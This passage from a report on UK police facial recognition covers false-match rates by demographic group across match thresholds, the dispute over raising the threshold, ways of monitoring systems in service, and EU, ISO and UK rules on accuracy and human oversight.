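| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

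At the 0.80 setting, the false-match rate for Asian volunteers was 4.0%. A false match harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, who usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search picture. The strictest setting removed the false matches, but the system then found the right person for 98% of Asian volunteers, compared with 91% of white and 87% of Black volunteers.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. This is the ratio at a match threshold of 0.80, and it is very uncertain because the 0.1% false match rate for white women probably comes from a single false match. The ratio drops to 12 at a threshold of 0.75 and to 5 at 0.70. But the difference between the groups is beyond doubt, and it grows in percentage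 points as the threshold falls.

The test also shows why repeated pictures of one person should not be counted as independent trials. If the 3,914 searches had been independent, the standard error of the 2.7% would be 0.26 percentage points. The National Physical Laboratory gives 0.5, so the searches provided only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. There were no false matches at 0.90, which would put the upper limit on the false match rate at 0.08% if all the searches were independent, but at 0.7% if each volunteer counts as one trial.

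Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to police work. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, far better than much security footage. The real database is also about 100 times as large, and more photographs give more chances of a false match. In the laboratory's evaluation of the Essex software, a watchlist ten times as long produced ten times as many false matches. If each photograph in the police database added an independent chance of error, the 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19%. Several photographs of the same person would make the increase smaller, and a different mix of people could make it larger or smaller.

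### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold that autumn, but soon reversed the change after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches with a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%. The council wrote in its documents that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but harmed operations.

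The Home Office and the council would not disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office says the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the system reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below.

The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many real suspects the police lost. Even the strictest setting in the table finds 92% of the people it should, so either most of the lost matches were false, or pictures from real cases score much lower than the volunteers' photographs. Running the same searches at both thresholds and recording which matches proved right would have shown which explanation was correct.

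In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that forces often lacked the information to judge how much face searches helped, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigator review every match and look for other evidence. The laboratory did not test this step, and the inspectors found that investigators sometimes acted on a match without other supporting evidence. The face-matching experiments described earlier also give little reason to assume that reviewers catch most errors.

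The government plans to replace the algorithm with one from Idemia. Another Home Office *Summary* (2025) says that this algorithm has accurate settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance", but there may still be some variation. With Cognitec's algorithm at 0.85, the laboratory could not establish a significant difference between rates of 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women. The test had only 60 Black women, so even if none of them had produced a false match, the true share who would could be as high as 5%. A buyer would learn more from an upper limit for each group than from the absence of a significant difference.

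### Monitoring in service

A test before installation cannot cover later changes, such as a new lens, a software update or a change in the people who pass the camera. Operators need several kinds of check because each misses errors that another might find.

In an audit, someone labels a random sample of the system's outputs by hand. A sample of alerts measures precision but not recall, so the audit must also include clips without an alert. In the fall-alarm example, 2 of 9,882 such clips contained a missed fall, so an audit of 300 of them has a 6% chance of including at least one. Sampling more clips that scored just below the threshold improves the odds, but it misses falls that the system scored very low.

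Another problem is that required audits are not always done. UK police forces must audit 1% of their face-search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the inspectorate's figures for England and Wales. Two forces audited the required 1% and ten audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 sent incomplete returns or none.

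**Checks on input quality.** Software can measure brightness and sharpness, detect missing frames, and tell whether a camera has moved by checking the positions of fixed landmarks. Such checks could reject the blurred or multi-face pictures that police uploaded for searches, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*. They would still accept a sharp picture of a cargo tricycle, or of a helmet that no longer meets the rules. Estimates of accuracy made without labels can add a warning, provided their assumptions about how the data have changed are correct.

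**Operator corrections.** A department can count misread plates by recording its staff's decisions, as Roseville did. These records omit wanted cars that never triggered an alert and errors that staff accepted. A fall in corrections could mean that the system has improved or that people have stopped checking. Inserting staged cases with known answers helps to determine which.

**Rules for switching off.** An operator can decide in advance what will stop the system, who has the authority to stop it and what will replace it. Suppose a camera that detects falls averages ten false alarms a week, and the rule is to stop using it if there are 20 or more in a week. If false alarms are independent, chance alone would trigger the rule about once in five and a half years. But if the average rose to 15 a week, it would still take eight weeks on average to trigger the rule. Missed falls would never trigger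 it, because they do not add to the number of false alarms. Essex Police stopped using live face recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, which shows that stopping is practical.

Findings also have to reach the people responsible for oversight. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (December 2025) that it had only just learned of the bias in the police database's algorithm, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

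### What official documents require

The EU's AI Act sets rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for biometrics and law enforcement. Its *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout a system's life. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which measure they used. The article sets no minimum accuracy and does not mention calibration or abstention, so a provider could report a single average for all conditions.

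The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

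An inspector can check that a system has a stop button, but testing whether operators resist the system's wrong advice requires an experiment with people. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover human oversight requirements.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Under a 2026 amendment, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though a separate rule covers those meant for public authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The technical standards that would add detail to the articles are also late. By October 2026, only the quality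 management standard had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a specification on uncertainty, ISO/IEC TS 25223. A proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, outlines definitions, a survey of methods, and a chapter of guidance and requirements. *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute (ISS), shows that in May 2026 the project was still at the early stage it had entered in August 2024. Vendors therefore cannot yet claim to meet a finished version.

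ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that occur even though no part has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. It classifies driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers have to test the known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to justify their own target error rate, because the standard does not set one for all vehicles.

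The EU's rules do not bind British police, but the UK government plans its own law. Forces would have to show evidence from independent testing that their face-recognition software is not biased by age, gender or race, and a new regulator could pause its use, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.
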